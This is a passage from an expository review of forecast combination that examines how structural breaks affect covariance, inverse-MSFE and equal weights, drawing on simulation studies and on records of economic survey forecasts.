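Su and colleagues shrink the combination weights towards prior weights based on past performance, but also adjust them using the current forecasts. They choose non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise the sum of two terms. In the simplest form, the first term adds up each squared weight times the squared distance of that forecast from the centre of the group. The second is a penalty λ times the sum of squared differences between the weights and the prior weights, which the forecaster can take from any other combination method.

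For the earlier forecasts of 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, with their average as the centre and λ = 0.2, the method assigns weights of 0.36, 0.44 and 0.20 if past performance gives all three the same prior weight. If the third forecaster has an excellent record, reflected in prior weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the weights become 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so a good record partly offsets the penalty for being an outlier. Luo and colleagues' diversity signal has a positive coefficient, so it raises the outlier's weight instead. After a break, the outlier may be the one model that has captured the change or the one that the change has made less accurate, and the current forecasts alone are not enough to tell which.

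Su and colleagues prove that, as the number of forecasters grows, their method's MSFE approaches the unavoidable noise at the same rate as the plain average's. The proof assumes that the forecasts are independent draws from a common distribution and does not cover changes in the forecasters' relative accuracy.

With two forecasts, both are equally far from their average, so the current forecasts give no reason to favour either one. In this case the method shrinks the prior weights towards equality, keeping a share λ/(λ + d) of their distance from equal weights, where d is the square of half the gap between the forecasts. With λ = 0.25, the weights keep 96% of that distance when the forecasts are 0.2 apart and half when they are 1 apart. The shrinkage is strongest when the forecasts are far apart, which is when a wrong weight changes the combined forecast most.

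## What simulations with known breaks show

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the break and can run the same experiment without it, so any difference between the two results comes from the break. Records of real forecasts don't allow this comparison. Miller, Clemen and Winkler (1992), in *The effect of nonstationarity on combined forecasts*, noted that research on combination had mostly assumed a stationary process. They simulated a shift and compared a range of combination methods, especially in the periods around it. Later studies have varied what breaks and when.

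### A shift just after the weights are set

Hendry and Clements simulated a situation like the ice-cream example. The outcome is the sum of two variables, again labeled temperature and visitors here, plus noise with a variance of 0.16. Each of two models uses only one of the variables. In each run, they fit both models to T observations, compute weights from the models' errors on those same observations, and forecast the next period. In the simplest design, the temperature jumps in the forecast period, so the weights cannot reflect the jump. Each setting has 50,000 runs.

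In the settings below, visitors vary more than temperature (standard deviations of 1.5 and 1), and their correlation is 0.75. The visitor model is more accurate before the shift, and the covariance method gives it an average weight of 0.61.

| Shift in temperature | T | MSFE, equal weights | MSFE, covariance weights | MSFE, inverse-MSFE weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
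| None | 20 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| One standard deviation | 20 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Two standard deviations | 20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The three settings with T = 20 differ only in the shift. Without a shift, the MSFE of covariance weights is 7% lower than that of equal weights. It is 10% higher with the smaller shift and 41% higher with the larger one. A break alone can therefore make estimated weights less accurate than equal weights, even where they would otherwise have been more accurate despite a short sample.

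All three combinations still did far better than either model. After the smaller shift, the visitor model had an MSFE of 1.64 and the temperature model 2.52. As in the ice-cream example with positively correlated predictors, the two models err in opposite directions. The visitor model forecasts one unit too low. The temperature model, whose estimated coefficient on temperature is 2.13 instead of 1, forecasts about 1.1 units too high. These errors nearly cancel in any combination with weights near one half.

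### Why the ranking reverses

After the smaller shift, the bias is −0.06 with equal weights and 0.19 with covariance weights. Subtracting the squared biases from the two MSFEs leaves error variances of 0.306 and 0.304, so nearly all of the difference in MSFE comes from bias.

The two models' biases would cancel with a weight of 0.53 on the visitor model, and the equal weight of 0.5 is closer to this than the covariance weight of 0.61. Covariance weights minimise the error variance before the shift, and the estimation window contains no information about which weights will cancel the biases after it. In other settings the covariance weights happen to be closer. The next table compares four settings, all with T = 20. Temperature and visitors have a correlation of 0.75 in the first three and are uncorrelated in the last.

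| Setting | Weight on visitor model that cancels the biases | Average covariance weight on it | MSFE, equal | MSFE, covariance | MSFE, inverse-MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature up, visitors more variable | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Temperature up, temperature more variable | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Temperature up and visitors down, visitors more variable | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.37 | 0.68 | 1.22 |
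| Temperature up and visitors down, equally variable | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

When temperature is the more variable of the two, the temperature model is more accurate before the shift and less biased after it, overshooting by 0.75 units while the visitor model undershoots by 1.5. Covariance weights already favour the temperature model, so the combined forecast has a bias of only 0.13, compared with 0.38 under equal weights.

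In the third setting, both variables shift by two standard deviations in opposite directions. The temperature model's forecast is then 5.1 units too high and the visitor model's is 3.2 units too low. Because the forecasts are 8.3 units apart, moving the weight by 0.01 changes the combined forecast by 0.08. The inverse-MSFE weight of 0.69 on the visitor model is only 0.05 above the covariance weight, but this raises the MSFE from 0.68 to 1.22.

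In the last setting, the MSFE of covariance weights is 0.36 higher than that of equal weights. Their bias of 0.22 contributes only 0.05, its square, and most of the rest is sampling error. By the formula from the second section, a weight estimated from 20 errors has a standard deviation of about 0.14 in this setting. Without a shift, this would add 0.04 to the MSFE. After the shift, the two forecasts are 3.9 units apart, and the same uncertainty adds about 0.3. A break that drives the forecasts apart can therefore increase the MSFE from the same sampling error about eightfold, so the harm from short samples and the harm from breaks cannot simply be added.

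### How often covariance weights won

Hendry and Clements conclude that averaging may well do better than estimated weights when there are location shifts. Their simulations show the advantage of averaging more clearly against single models than against covariance weights. Covariance weights had the lower MSFE in 12 of the 20 settings in which one or both predictors shift, equal weights had the lower MSFE in seven, and the two tied in one.

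The results depend heavily on the correlation between the two predictors. When it is 0.75, the two models' errors have a correlation of −0.40 before the shift, because the estimated effect of each model's variable includes part of the other variable's effect. Negative error correlations are very rare in Elliott's survey data. When the predictors have a correlation of −0.75, the errors have a correlation of 0.79, which is closer to the survey data. In the eight settings with a predictor correlation of −0.75, covariance weights did better in six, tied in one and did worse in one.

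In most of these eight settings, the shift makes both models forecast too low, so averaging cannot cancel the biases. In one example, temperature, the more variable predictor, rises by two standard deviations, and the temperature model forecasts 1.5 units too low and the visitor model 3.0. Covariance weights put −0.11 on the visitor model and reach an MSFE of 2.62, against 5.90 for equal weights. The negative weight helps here, although it looks fragile, because the shift biases the visitor model more than the temperature model. Covariance weights lost in only one setting, where the two predictors shifted in opposite directions and the models' biases had opposite signs. Equal weights cancelled most of the bias in that setting, while covariance weights left nearly all of the visitor model's bias.

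Hendry and Clements also repeated the basic experiment with persistent predictors, each keeping 90% of its value from one period to the next. Covariance weights then beat equal weights in all ten settings with a shift. In the case where the smaller shift had raised the MSFE of covariance weights above that of equal weights, covariance weights now have an MSFE of 0.92, against 1.17 for equal weights. Persistence makes the predictors about five times as variable, so leaving one out raises the MSFE more and good weights reduce it more. The shift is no larger than before, and its effect on the bias is almost unchanged, so it is now too small to outweigh the gain from good weights.

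### Breaks in the relationship itself

Another set of simulations changes the equation that links the predictors to the outcome, but not the predictors themselves. The change comes two or five periods before the end of a 20-period sample, so the weights depend mostly on data from before the change. In six of the twelve settings, the outcome rises by a constant 0.8, and in the other six the effect of temperature doubles.

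Covariance weights had the lower MSFE in all six settings with a constant rise, and equal weights did in all six with a doubled effect. The constant rise is a common shift, so it makes both models' forecasts too low by the same amount (0.61 units if it began five periods before the end). Consistent with the algebra, this does not change which weights are best. The advantage of covariance weights is small when the predictors' correlation is 0.75 (an MSFE of 0.67 against 0.68) and larger when it is −0.75 (1.01 against 1.20).

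Doubling the effect of temperature changes which model is better. Before the break, the visitor model had about half the MSFE of the temperature model. Afterwards its MSFE is higher, because it omits what is now the more important variable, but it still gets the larger estimated weight. With a correlation of 0.75 and five periods of new data, covariance weights have an MSFE of 1.38, compared with 1.31 for equal weights. The models have no bias in these settings, so the higher MSFE of covariance weights comes from outdated variances and covariances, together with sampling error.

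A final set adds a third variable that both models omit and that shifts just before the forecast. Equal weights had the lower MSFE in eight of these twelve settings, including all four in which nothing else shifted and the sample had only 10 or 20 periods. The authors chose all these settings to illustrate possibilities, so the tallies don't estimate how often covariance weights would lose in practice.

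### Two breaks and a rolling window

In Hendry and Clements's basic design, the experiment ends one period after the break, so the weights never reflect forecast errors made after it. Qian and colleagues followed the weights for longer. They simulated 150 periods of a series that depends on its last four values for the first 50 periods, on its last two for the next 50, and on only its last one after that. Six autoregressive models, with one to six past values, supplied the forecasts. The evaluation covers the last 100 periods, averaged over 100 runs. The next table gives the average squared error relative to that of equal weights, with standard errors in brackets.

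| Errors used for the weights | Regression weights | Inverse-MSFE weights | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.026 (0.011) | 1.005 (0.003) | 1.047 (0.010) |
| Last 40 | 1.060 (0.033) | 0.992 (0.002) | 0.991 (0.009) |
| Last 20 | 1.64 (0.42) | 0.980 (0.003) | 0.952 (0.007) |

When weights are estimated from all past errors, every method does slightly worse than equal weights. With a shorter window, the two methods that ignore covariances do slightly better than equal weights. Yang's AFTER algorithm gains the most. Regression weights perform worse with the shorter window because they require estimating six coefficients from as few as 20 observations. Even without a break, covariance weights for six forecasts would lose 36% to sampling error with 20 past errors and 15% with 40.

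The figure of 1.64 is much less certain than the others. It is only about one and a half standard errors above 1, which suggests that a few disastrous runs produced much of it. Qian and colleagues reported the same figures and standard errors in the published 2019 version.

Another problem with the design is that the coefficients on past values are random draws between 0 and 1. Four such coefficients add up to less than one in only one draw out of 24, and the series grows explosively when they add up to more than one. Neither version mentions discarding the explosive draws. If none were discarded, most of the runs start with an explosive series, and the errors just after the first break may dominate the averages. A short window has opposite effects on simple and ambitious methods, which agrees with the theory, but the size of these effects is a poor guide to what would happen with series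 such as inflation or output growth.

### Forecasters whose accuracy changes

Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, simulated forecast errors directly instead of building models that produce them. Each error is the sum of a shock common to all forecasters, with a variance of 1, and the forecaster's own bias and noise. This let Zhao change one forecaster's accuracy by a known amount at a known time. Each simulated record has 300 periods, of which the last 240 count, and the panels have five or 30 forecasters. For each exercise, Zhao drew 1,000 sets of biases and variances and ran 200 simulations with each set.

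One pair of simulations isolates the effect of a break in bias. Each of 30 forecasters has a bias between 1 and 2 and a noise variance of 1. The biases stay fixed in one version, while in the other every forecaster gets a new random bias from the same range after period 180. The table gives the MSFE relative to equal weights. It includes a method by Alessio Sancetta that updates the weights multiplicatively but lets none fall below half the equal weight.

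| Method | Constant biases | New biases after period 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-MSFE weights, last 24 errors | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| AFTER | 0.913 | 1.002 |
| Sancetta's method | 0.858 | 0.885 |

The break eliminates AFTER's gain but has little effect on the other methods. These averages cover 120 periods before the break and 120 after it, so they understate the peak loss in accuracy. Shortly after the break, relative MSFE rose by more than 30% for a version of AFTER designed to resist outliers, by 13% for Sancetta's method, and by 4% for inverse-MSFE weights. The last two had returned to their old levels by the end of the record, while AFTER was still 10% worse than before the break.

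However, instability is not the main reason for AFTER's poor results elsewhere in the study. With five forecasters and biases between 0 and 1, its MSFE was 37% above that of equal weights when nothing changed and 42% above it with the break. AFTER tends to put most of the weight on one forecaster, which gives up most of the benefit of averaging in this design because each forecaster's own noise is independent of the others'.

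In another exercise the forecasters have no bias, but each break redraws their noise variances at random between 0.1 and 6.5. With five forecasters and one break, inverse-MSFE weights had a relative MSFE of 0.912 using the last 24 errors and 0.911 using the last 60. With three breaks, the figures were 0.930 and 0.950. More frequent breaks reduce the gain and favour the shorter window. Inverse-MSFE weights still beat equal weights with three breaks in 300 periods, because the forecasters differ so much in accuracy that the weights help even though they are out of date part of the time. With 30 forecasters and three breaks, the gain falls to about 2%, because averaging 30 independent errors already removes most of the noise.

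For AFTER, the shorter window made almost no difference in these exercises. Zhao shortened only the window for estimating each forecaster's error variance, and AFTER's weights still carried over from one period to the next, so old errors continued to affect them. Zhao therefore suggests resetting the weights to equality from time to time. The apparent conflict with Qian and colleagues arises because they dropped old errors from the whole calculation.

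Inverse-MSFE weights did somewhat worse under gradual change. When every forecaster's variance moved at a constant rate from one random value to another, the weights had a relative MSFE of 0.957 when estimated from the last 24 errors and 0.944 when estimated from the last 60. The longer window did better because the variances changed little within any one window compared with the noise in the estimates.

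Two other results on gradual change are harder to interpret. In one exercise, each forecaster is equally likely to belong to a good group or a poor group and stays in it throughout. In the other, the groups slowly trade places. Inverse-MSFE weights should gain several per cent in the first case, because the difference between the groups is large and lasting. But the reported figures with 24 errors are 1.006 and 1.011, about the same in both cases and no better than equal weights. These figures would make sense if all the forecasters in a panel belonged to the same group, but Zhao describes a different design.

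### Correcting the combined forecast

After a break, a forecaster can keep the weights and adjust the combined forecast instead. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* adds a share γ of the combined forecast's last error to the next forecast. If the last forecast was two units too low and γ is 0.5, the next one goes up by one unit. In Bates and Granger's airline example for 1953, this correction reduces the equal-weighted forecast's MSFE from 150 to 103.

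The correction works when errors persist. If r is the correlation between one combined error and the next, and the error variance is stable, the correction multiplies the MSFE by

1 + γ² − 2γr.

It therefore helps only if r is greater than γ/2, or 0.25 for γ = 0.5. In the airline data r was about 0.54.

A break can move r across this threshold. The simulation combines two forecasts with equal weights over 120 periods and changes the persistence of their errors halfway through. It compares a correction that fixes γ at 0.5 with one that estimates γ from all past errors, including those from before the break. Each figure below is the MSFE after the break relative to that of the uncorrected combination, averaged over 5,000 runs.

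| Persistence of the two errors | Fixed γ, first 12 periods | Estimated γ, first 12 periods | Fixed γ, later | Estimated γ, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Rises from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in one forecast only | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

When persistence falls in both forecasts, r drops from 0.73 to 0.15 and the correction starts to make things worse. With γ fixed at 0.5, the formula gives a ratio of 1.10, close to the simulated 1.11. When persistence rises, the correction helps a lot. When persistence falls in only one forecast, the other forecast's errors keep r at about 0.61, and the correction still helps.

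The fixed share does better than the estimated one in every column because the estimate starts near the old value of r and moves slowly. Equal weights can beat estimated weights after a break for the same reason. A comparison over the whole record would hide the failure. When persistence falls, the fixed correction still reduces the MSFE by 27% over all 120 periods, entirely because of its gains before the break.

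These simulated breaks change how long errors last but not their average. A location shift would change the average, creating a bias that the correction could reduce. If the combined errors are otherwise uncorrelated and a break adds a lasting bias of b, a correction with γ = 0.5 halves the bias from the second period on but raises the noise variance by a quarter. It therefore helps once b exceeds 0.58 standard deviations of the noise.

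The simulation also assumes that forecasters know their last error before they make the next forecast, but in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters they usually don't. When the previous quarter's error was known, γ = 0.5 reduced the root MSFE for unemployment by 14% over 1969 to 2025, excluding 2020 to 2022. The reduction was 5% with an estimate of the current quarter in place of the missing outcome. With only published outcomes, the best fixed share reduced it by 1%. When the pandemic years are included and the previous error is known, correcting with γ = 0.5 makes the forecasts 16% worse, because it carries huge one-off errors into the next quarter.

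### How closely the designs resemble real forecasting

The correlation between forecasters' errors matters in all these designs, and it is often too low. Zhao reports that the simulated ranges of biases and variances are largely consistent with the US survey. But the errors of two unbiased forecasters have a correlation of 0.5 if each has a noise variance of 1, and only 0.2 if each has a noise variance of 4. Both correlations are well below the usual values in Elliott's survey data. When correlations are low, a plain average of many forecasts is very accurate, and no weighting method can improve on it much.

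The results depend just as much on when accuracy is measured. Most of Hendry and Clements's settings measure it in the first period after a shift, when the weights are most out of date. Zhao's figures average over 240 periods with at most three breaks, so the weights have long stretches without breaks in which to recover. Neither study shows how long weights stay useful on real data, which depends on how often breaks occur.

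None of these studies shows how the full covariance weights recover after a break, as new errors fill the window. According to the algebra, they should overtake equal weights again at that stage. Hendry and Clements test covariance weights, but the window in their simulations contains at most five periods of new data. Qian et al. and Zhao track weights through a break, but they use regression weights or methods that ignore covariances.

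Aiolfi and colleagues addressed the question of what real breaks look like more directly by starting from US economic data. They estimated models in which a few common factors drive many economic series, then simulated new data from these models. Some simulations had no breaks, while others had breaks in how strongly the series respond to the factors, in how the factors move over time, or in the factors' variances and covariances. They then checked whether standard combination methods did as well in the simulated data as in the actual data.

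Without breaks, the simulated combinations could not reproduce the empirical record. Adding breaks brought the results modestly closer, particularly breaks in the responses to the factors or in the factors' movements. Aiolfi and colleagues conclude that instability partly explains why simple combinations beat the best individual model. This is weaker evidence about covariance weights, because the comparison is with a single model and covariance-weighted combinations can also spread the risk that one model fails. The simulated breaks are also assumptions, so the part they leave unexplained could reflect real breaks of another kind or size, as well as causes unrelated to breaks.

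## What records of economic forecasts show

To test weights on real forecasts, researchers go through past dates one period at a time. At each date, they compute weights from the errors a forecaster would have known by then, combine that date's forecasts, and score the result against the outcome. Statistical offices revise their figures for years, so the more careful studies use the data as first published.

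Studies estimate different kinds of weights, and several of the best-known comparisons don't include covariance weights. If a plain average forecasts more accurately than regression weights or inverse-MSFE weights, that is little evidence about how covariance weights would perform.

### The first data set

The British output data that Bates and Granger used show why it matters when the weights are calculated. In Hendry and Clements's reanalysis, described earlier, the weight of 0.16 on the linear trend was calculated from the full set of errors, which no forecaster had at the time. That weight made the combination slightly more accurate than the exponential trend alone, but correcting the exponential forecasts for bias improved accuracy more. Over 1950 to 1965, the linear trend's squared errors sum to 263.3, about three times the sum for the exponential trend. Differencing the linear model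 reduces its sum to 73.9.

The yearly errors in Hendry and Clements's table allow a fairer test. Up to 1960, the linear trend was much more accurate, with squared errors summing to about 23, against 71 for the exponential trend. Output then grew faster than the linear trend, and from 1962 to 1965 the sums were about 228 for the linear trend and 12 for the exponential.

Weights chosen to minimise the squared errors of 1950 to 1961 would have put 0.76 on the linear trend for 1962, just as it began to fail. Updating the weights each year would have lowered that figure to 0.47, 0.23 and 0.20 over the next three years. The squared errors of this combination from 1962 to 1965 sum to about 67, compared with 76 for equal weights. The estimated weights adjusted quickly because the linear trend's new errors were so large that they soon outweighed the earlier ones. Both combinations did far worse than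 the exponential trend alone.

This may not have been a structural break. A straight line fitted to a series that grows by a steady percentage will eventually fall behind it, even if nothing about the series changes. Hendry and Clements treat a wrongly specified trend as nearly equivalent to a shift, because it has similar effects on forecasts.

### Four forecasters of US output

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested the full covariance weights. They combined forecasts of nominal and real US gross national product from three commercial forecasters and the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis. The forecasts cover 1971 to 1982, at horizons of one to four quarters. For each combined forecast, they estimated the covariance matrix from the preceding 20 errors, which left about 26 forecasts to score at each horizon.

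The next table gives MSFEs relative to equal weights, calculated from their results. The last column uses a Bayesian version that mixes the estimated covariance matrix in equal parts with one in which all forecasters have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.7.

| Variable and horizon | Covariance weights | Inverse-MSFE weights | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, 1 quarter | 1.39 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
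| Nominal, 2 quarters | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Nominal, 3 quarters | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Nominal, 4 quarters | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Real, 1 quarter | 1.22 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Real, 2 quarters | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Real, 3 quarters | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Real, 4 quarters | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

Covariance weights did worse in seven of the eight cases, and their MSFE was 25% higher on average. Sampling error alone would produce an increase close to this. With four forecasts and 20 past errors, the formula from the second section gives an expected increase of 3/16, or 19%, and the difference is small given how much the eight ratios vary. The Bayesian version removed about nine tenths of the increase without using any newer data.

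The forecasters' errors had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, so the weights varied widely. In one case, the weights were estimated from a window of only five errors and ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The four forecasts of growth ranged from 3.3% to 8.5%, but the combined forecast was −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%.

Clemen and Winkler tried windows of 5, 10 and 15 errors and found only minor improvements and some losses, which suggests that outdated errors were not the main problem. They also tried discounting old errors. Mild discounting, with each error counting 1.1 times as much as the one before it, lowered the mean absolute error by 2.2%. A factor of 1.8 raised it by 23.4%, which is unsurprising because it leaves an effective sample of about 3.5 errors for four forecasts. They suggested that the process may have been fairly stable.

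Inverse-MSFE weights are a cleaner check because they have little sampling error. Changing their window also made very little difference. However, the four forecasters were similarly accurate, so these weights stayed nearly equal whatever the window, and only a large change in relative accuracy would have shown up.

Clemen and Winkler also tried giving all the weight to the forecaster with the smallest error in the previous period. This lowered the MSFE by 12.2% on average compared with covariance weights, while choosing the forecaster with the largest error lowered it by 10.6%. The most recent error evidently contained almost no information about which forecaster would do better next.

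Unrestricted regression weights with an intercept, which Granger and Ramanathan preferred, had an average MSFE 29% higher than equal weights. Correcting the forecasts for their average errors also made the combinations slightly worse, because the biases were small and hard to estimate.

An earlier study by Winkler and Makridakis (1983) gives more support to weighting. They combined forecasts from methods that extrapolate a series from its own past, and weights that ignored the covariances did well. Clemen and Winkler cite that success, but also cite the study as a reason to expect trouble from the full covariance matrix. The study therefore favors weights based on past accuracy alone over weights that also use estimated correlations.

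### Many predictors and many variables

Stock and Watson's seven-country study combined up to 73 forecasts, for which a full covariance matrix has 2,701 distinct entries, and its data cover at most 164 quarters. The study's estimated weights came mainly from discounted past MSFEs and from regressions pulled towards equal weights, so the success of the mean there does not show how well covariance weights perform.

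Stock and Watson also let regression weights drift from quarter to quarter, so their results bear on instability. The combinations that did best were those that responded least to recent performance, even though weights that follow the best weights ought to have an advantage if the best weights change. Aiolfi and colleagues describe the wider record similarly, writing that gains from time-varying weights "have generally proved elusive".

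The best weights may have been stable, in which case adjusting them to recent errors only added noise, or they may have moved too fast or too unpredictably for any method to track. The second explanation fits the instability of Stock and Watson's individual forecasts better, but comparing average MSFEs isn't enough to establish which is correct.

Aiolfi and colleagues provide the broadest comparison for a single country. They forecast 14 US variables one to four quarters ahead, which makes 56 cases, using data as first published. They scored forecasts from 1989 to 2006 and used an expanding estimation window. They combined a mean of professional forecasts with forecasts from four time-series models, and equal weights performed best in 38 of the 56 cases.

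The losing method regressed the outcome on the survey mean, two nonlinear forecasts, up to eight past values of the series and up to five common factors. For every variable, horizon and date, a statistical criterion picked the best of 65,536 possible versions. A method that searches so many versions using so short a record is very easy to beat, and covariance weights need far fewer choices. In an earlier step, the same kind of regression lost to equal weights in 46 of 56 cases, which Aiolfi and colleagues attribute to the short samples.

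The count of 38 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the four horizons for each variable share much of the same history. It would be 2.7 standard deviations above an even split if the 56 cases were independent coin tosses, but the same proportion would be only 1.3 above if each variable effectively counted once. There was also little pattern in which method won. For the GDP price index, estimated weights won at one and three quarters ahead and lost at two and four. For unemployment, they did better overall.

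For the survey forecasts alone, Aiolfi and colleagues compared the plain average with inverse-MSFE weights and with weights based on an information criterion. The plain average again appeared best. It also beat every time-series model in 36 of the 56 cases, but in only 25 when they left out the data from before 1986, so the choice of starting date can change which kind of forecast looks better.

### Surveys in the euro area

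Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, combined forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their methods included least-squares estimates of the optimal weights, weights based on past performance, Bayesian shrinkage, trimmed means and principal components, which summarise the panel by a few common movements. For GDP growth and unemployment, only a few of these methods beat the plain average.

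Inflation was an exception, with stronger evidence that weighting helped. But anyone who tries many methods on one record will find some that beat the average by luck. Genre and colleagues warned that, once they allowed for the number of comparisons, the improvements might not last. The same caution applies to every study that reports the best of several methods, including those below.

Weighting helped with inflation but not with the other two variables, although the same forecasters predicted all three over the same years. A short sample alone doesn't explain this difference. Forecasters may differ more in their skill at predicting inflation, or their relative skill may last longer. Either would raise the gain from good weights without changing the estimation error.

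### Before and after the pandemic

*Flexible global forecast combinations* comes closest to a test around a known break. It uses the same European survey, with forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment one and two years ahead. To limit gaps in the data, it keeps only the 34 forecasters who made at least 40 forecasts of each kind. It has two test periods, 2017 to 2019 and 2020 to 2021. In the second, the pandemic caused a deep recession and inflation began to surge. The weights for that period use no errors from after 2019, so the results show how weights estimated before a break perform once it happens.

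The covariance weights include the ridge penalty described earlier, which pulls them towards equality. One version fixes the penalty in advance, and the other leaves out one past period at a time and chooses the penalty whose weights would have best predicted the omitted periods. The table gives MSFEs relative to equal weights, averaged over the six combinations of variable and horizon.

| Weights | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 |
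|---|---|---|
| Covariance weights, fixed penalty | 1.059 | 1.046 |
| Covariance weights, tuned penalty | 0.843 | 0.968 |
| Non-negative weights, fixed penalty | 0.991 | 1.006 |
| Non-negative weights, tuned penalty | 1.004 | 1.001 |

In the second row, the gain over equal weights shrinks from 16% to 3%, as one would expect if the pandemic had made the weights outdated. But in the first row, covariance weights did worse than equal weights in both periods, and by slightly more before the pandemic. A researcher who used only the fixed penalty and data from 2020 onward might have blamed the pandemic for a loss that existed before it.

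The pandemic changed the variance of the average forecaster's error for growth and inflation at both the one-year and two-year horizons (F tests, p < 0.001). The evidence for unemployment is weaker, with p-values of 0.068 at one year and 0.132 at two. The mean error did not change significantly, with p-values from 0.127 to 0.631. All these p-values are rough, because the data include only eight quarters after the break and successive forecasts are exposed to many of the same shocks.

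But the variance of the average error can change without the best weights changing. A shock common to all the forecasters, for example, leaves the covariance weights as good as before and pulls the ratio of the two MSFEs towards one.

If equal weights had an MSFE of 1 before the pandemic and the tuned covariance weights 0.843, a common shock that added 3.9 to both would raise the ratio to 4.743/4.9, or 0.968, the figure in the table. The MSFE of the covariance weights would still be lower by 0.157. This is only an illustration, since the published ratios are averages over six different tasks. But the spread of the individual results is also consistent with a common shock. With the fixed penalty, the six ratios ranged from 0.27 to 2.35 before the pandemic and from 0.91 to 1.27 during it. A large common shock would move the ratios towards one for both gains and losses, while outdated weights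 would mainly produce more losses.

Another comparison in the paper isolates sampling error by pooling the errors from all six tasks to estimate a single set of weights, instead of separate weights for each task. Pooling adds data without reaching further back in time, so any improvement comes from better estimation rather than more recent errors. With the fixed penalty, pooling cut the relative MSFE for 2017 to 2019 from 1.059 to 0.894, so sampling error was enough to turn a gain into a loss even before the pandemic.

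Pooling had less effect once the penalty was tuned, raising the figure slightly from 0.843 to 0.877. Tuning and pooling are partly substitutes because both steady the estimates, and pooling has a drawback if a forecaster who is good at inflation is poor at unemployment. For 2020 and 2021, *Flexible global forecast combinations* suggests a structural break as one possible explanation for its mixed results and recommends equal weights until more data arrive. The advice is sensible for a forecaster who can't tell what has changed, although there is little evidence that the old weights became harmful.

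### Recent methods that beat the average

Two recent studies report much larger gains from estimated weights. Luo and colleagues tested their particle-filter method on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US inflation and GDP growth from six time-series models, covering 1970 to 2009. The method keeps all weights positive and does not estimate a covariance matrix.

For inflation, the root mean squared forecast error (root MSFE) was 0.392 with equal weights, 0.252 with weights that drifted over time, and 0.227 when the method also favoured models that disagreed with the rest. For GDP growth, the figures were 0.865, 0.628 and 0.619. The lowest MSFE was therefore 66% below that of equal weights for inflation and 49% below for GDP growth. These gains are unusually large for positive weights on models that mostly had similar accuracy. The best single model for inflation had a root MSFE of 0.371.

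Part of the gain may come from how Luo and colleagues chose the method's starting values. They searched for the values that gave the best forecast scores for inflation, apparently over the evaluation period itself, which no forecaster in 1970 could have done. However, they used this search only for the version that favours disagreement, so it can't explain the fall from 0.392 to 0.252. One poor model, with a root MSFE of 0.750, also made the plain average worse than each of the other five models for inflation.

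For inflation, Luo and colleagues' method had the best probability forecasts at nearly every date, in the calm years from the 1980s to 2007 as well as in the turbulent 1970s. They attribute the method's success to weights that adapt to structural change, but an advantage that persists through calm years doesn't look like a response to breaks.

Their second application forecasts the monthly real price of oil from 1992 to 2024. Over the whole period, the adaptive weights were again more accurate, with a root MSFE of 1.337 one month ahead against 2.235 for equal weights. But when the price collapsed between June 2008 and January 2009, both a model based on other raw-material prices and a vector autoregression, which forecasts several series from their joint past, suddenly did much better than a no-change forecast one month ahead. Equal weights benefited because they already included both models.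 The adaptive weights became slightly less accurate, and they lost more accuracy at three and six months ahead. This agrees with the simulations, in which weights based on past errors do worst just after a sudden change.

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, combined forecasts of quarterly US GDP growth in ensembles of 1,000. Each forecast came from an echo state network, a neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so only its final layer is fitted. The networks in the simplest ensembles differed only in their random connections, while those in the most varied ensembles also differed in how long past data affected them and how strongly a penalty restricted the final layer.

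The next table gives results for one type of network over 48 quarters. Each MSFE is relative to that of a constant forecast equal to the average growth rate of the estimation sample. An autoregression on the previous quarter's growth had a relative MSFE of 0.758.

| Weights | Similar networks | Varied networks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.730 | 0.832 |
| Inverse-MSFE weights, rolling window | 0.727 | 0.802 |
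| Adaptive exponential weights | 0.590 | 0.484 |
| All weight on the past leader | 0.587 | 0.465 |

Following the past leader, the network with the lowest total squared error so far, beat equal weights in 14 of the study's 16 ensembles, and the adaptive exponential weights did so in all 16. Inverse-MSFE weights barely improved on equal weights because, with 1,000 forecasts, they gave too little weight to the few very good ones.

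None of these methods uses covariances, so the study provides no direct evidence about covariance weights. It does show how much the plain average depends on which forecasts it includes. In the varied ensembles, about a fifth of the networks had a penalty so heavy that their forecasts were close to zero. The equal-weight average included all of them and did worse than the simple autoregression.

The results also fit a stable ranking of the networks better than one that breaks keep changing. Following the leader weights all past losses equally, so it should do badly if the best network keeps changing. Ballarin and colleagues' theoretical guarantees similarly require each network's expected loss to stay constant over time. Still, with squared errors, one or two extreme quarters can decide which network leads, and 48 quarters is a short period for judging how long a lead lasts.

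### Why the usual tests rarely favour estimated weights

Many studies test whether the difference between estimated and equal weights is statistically significant. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual tests have so little power that they favour equal weights almost by default.

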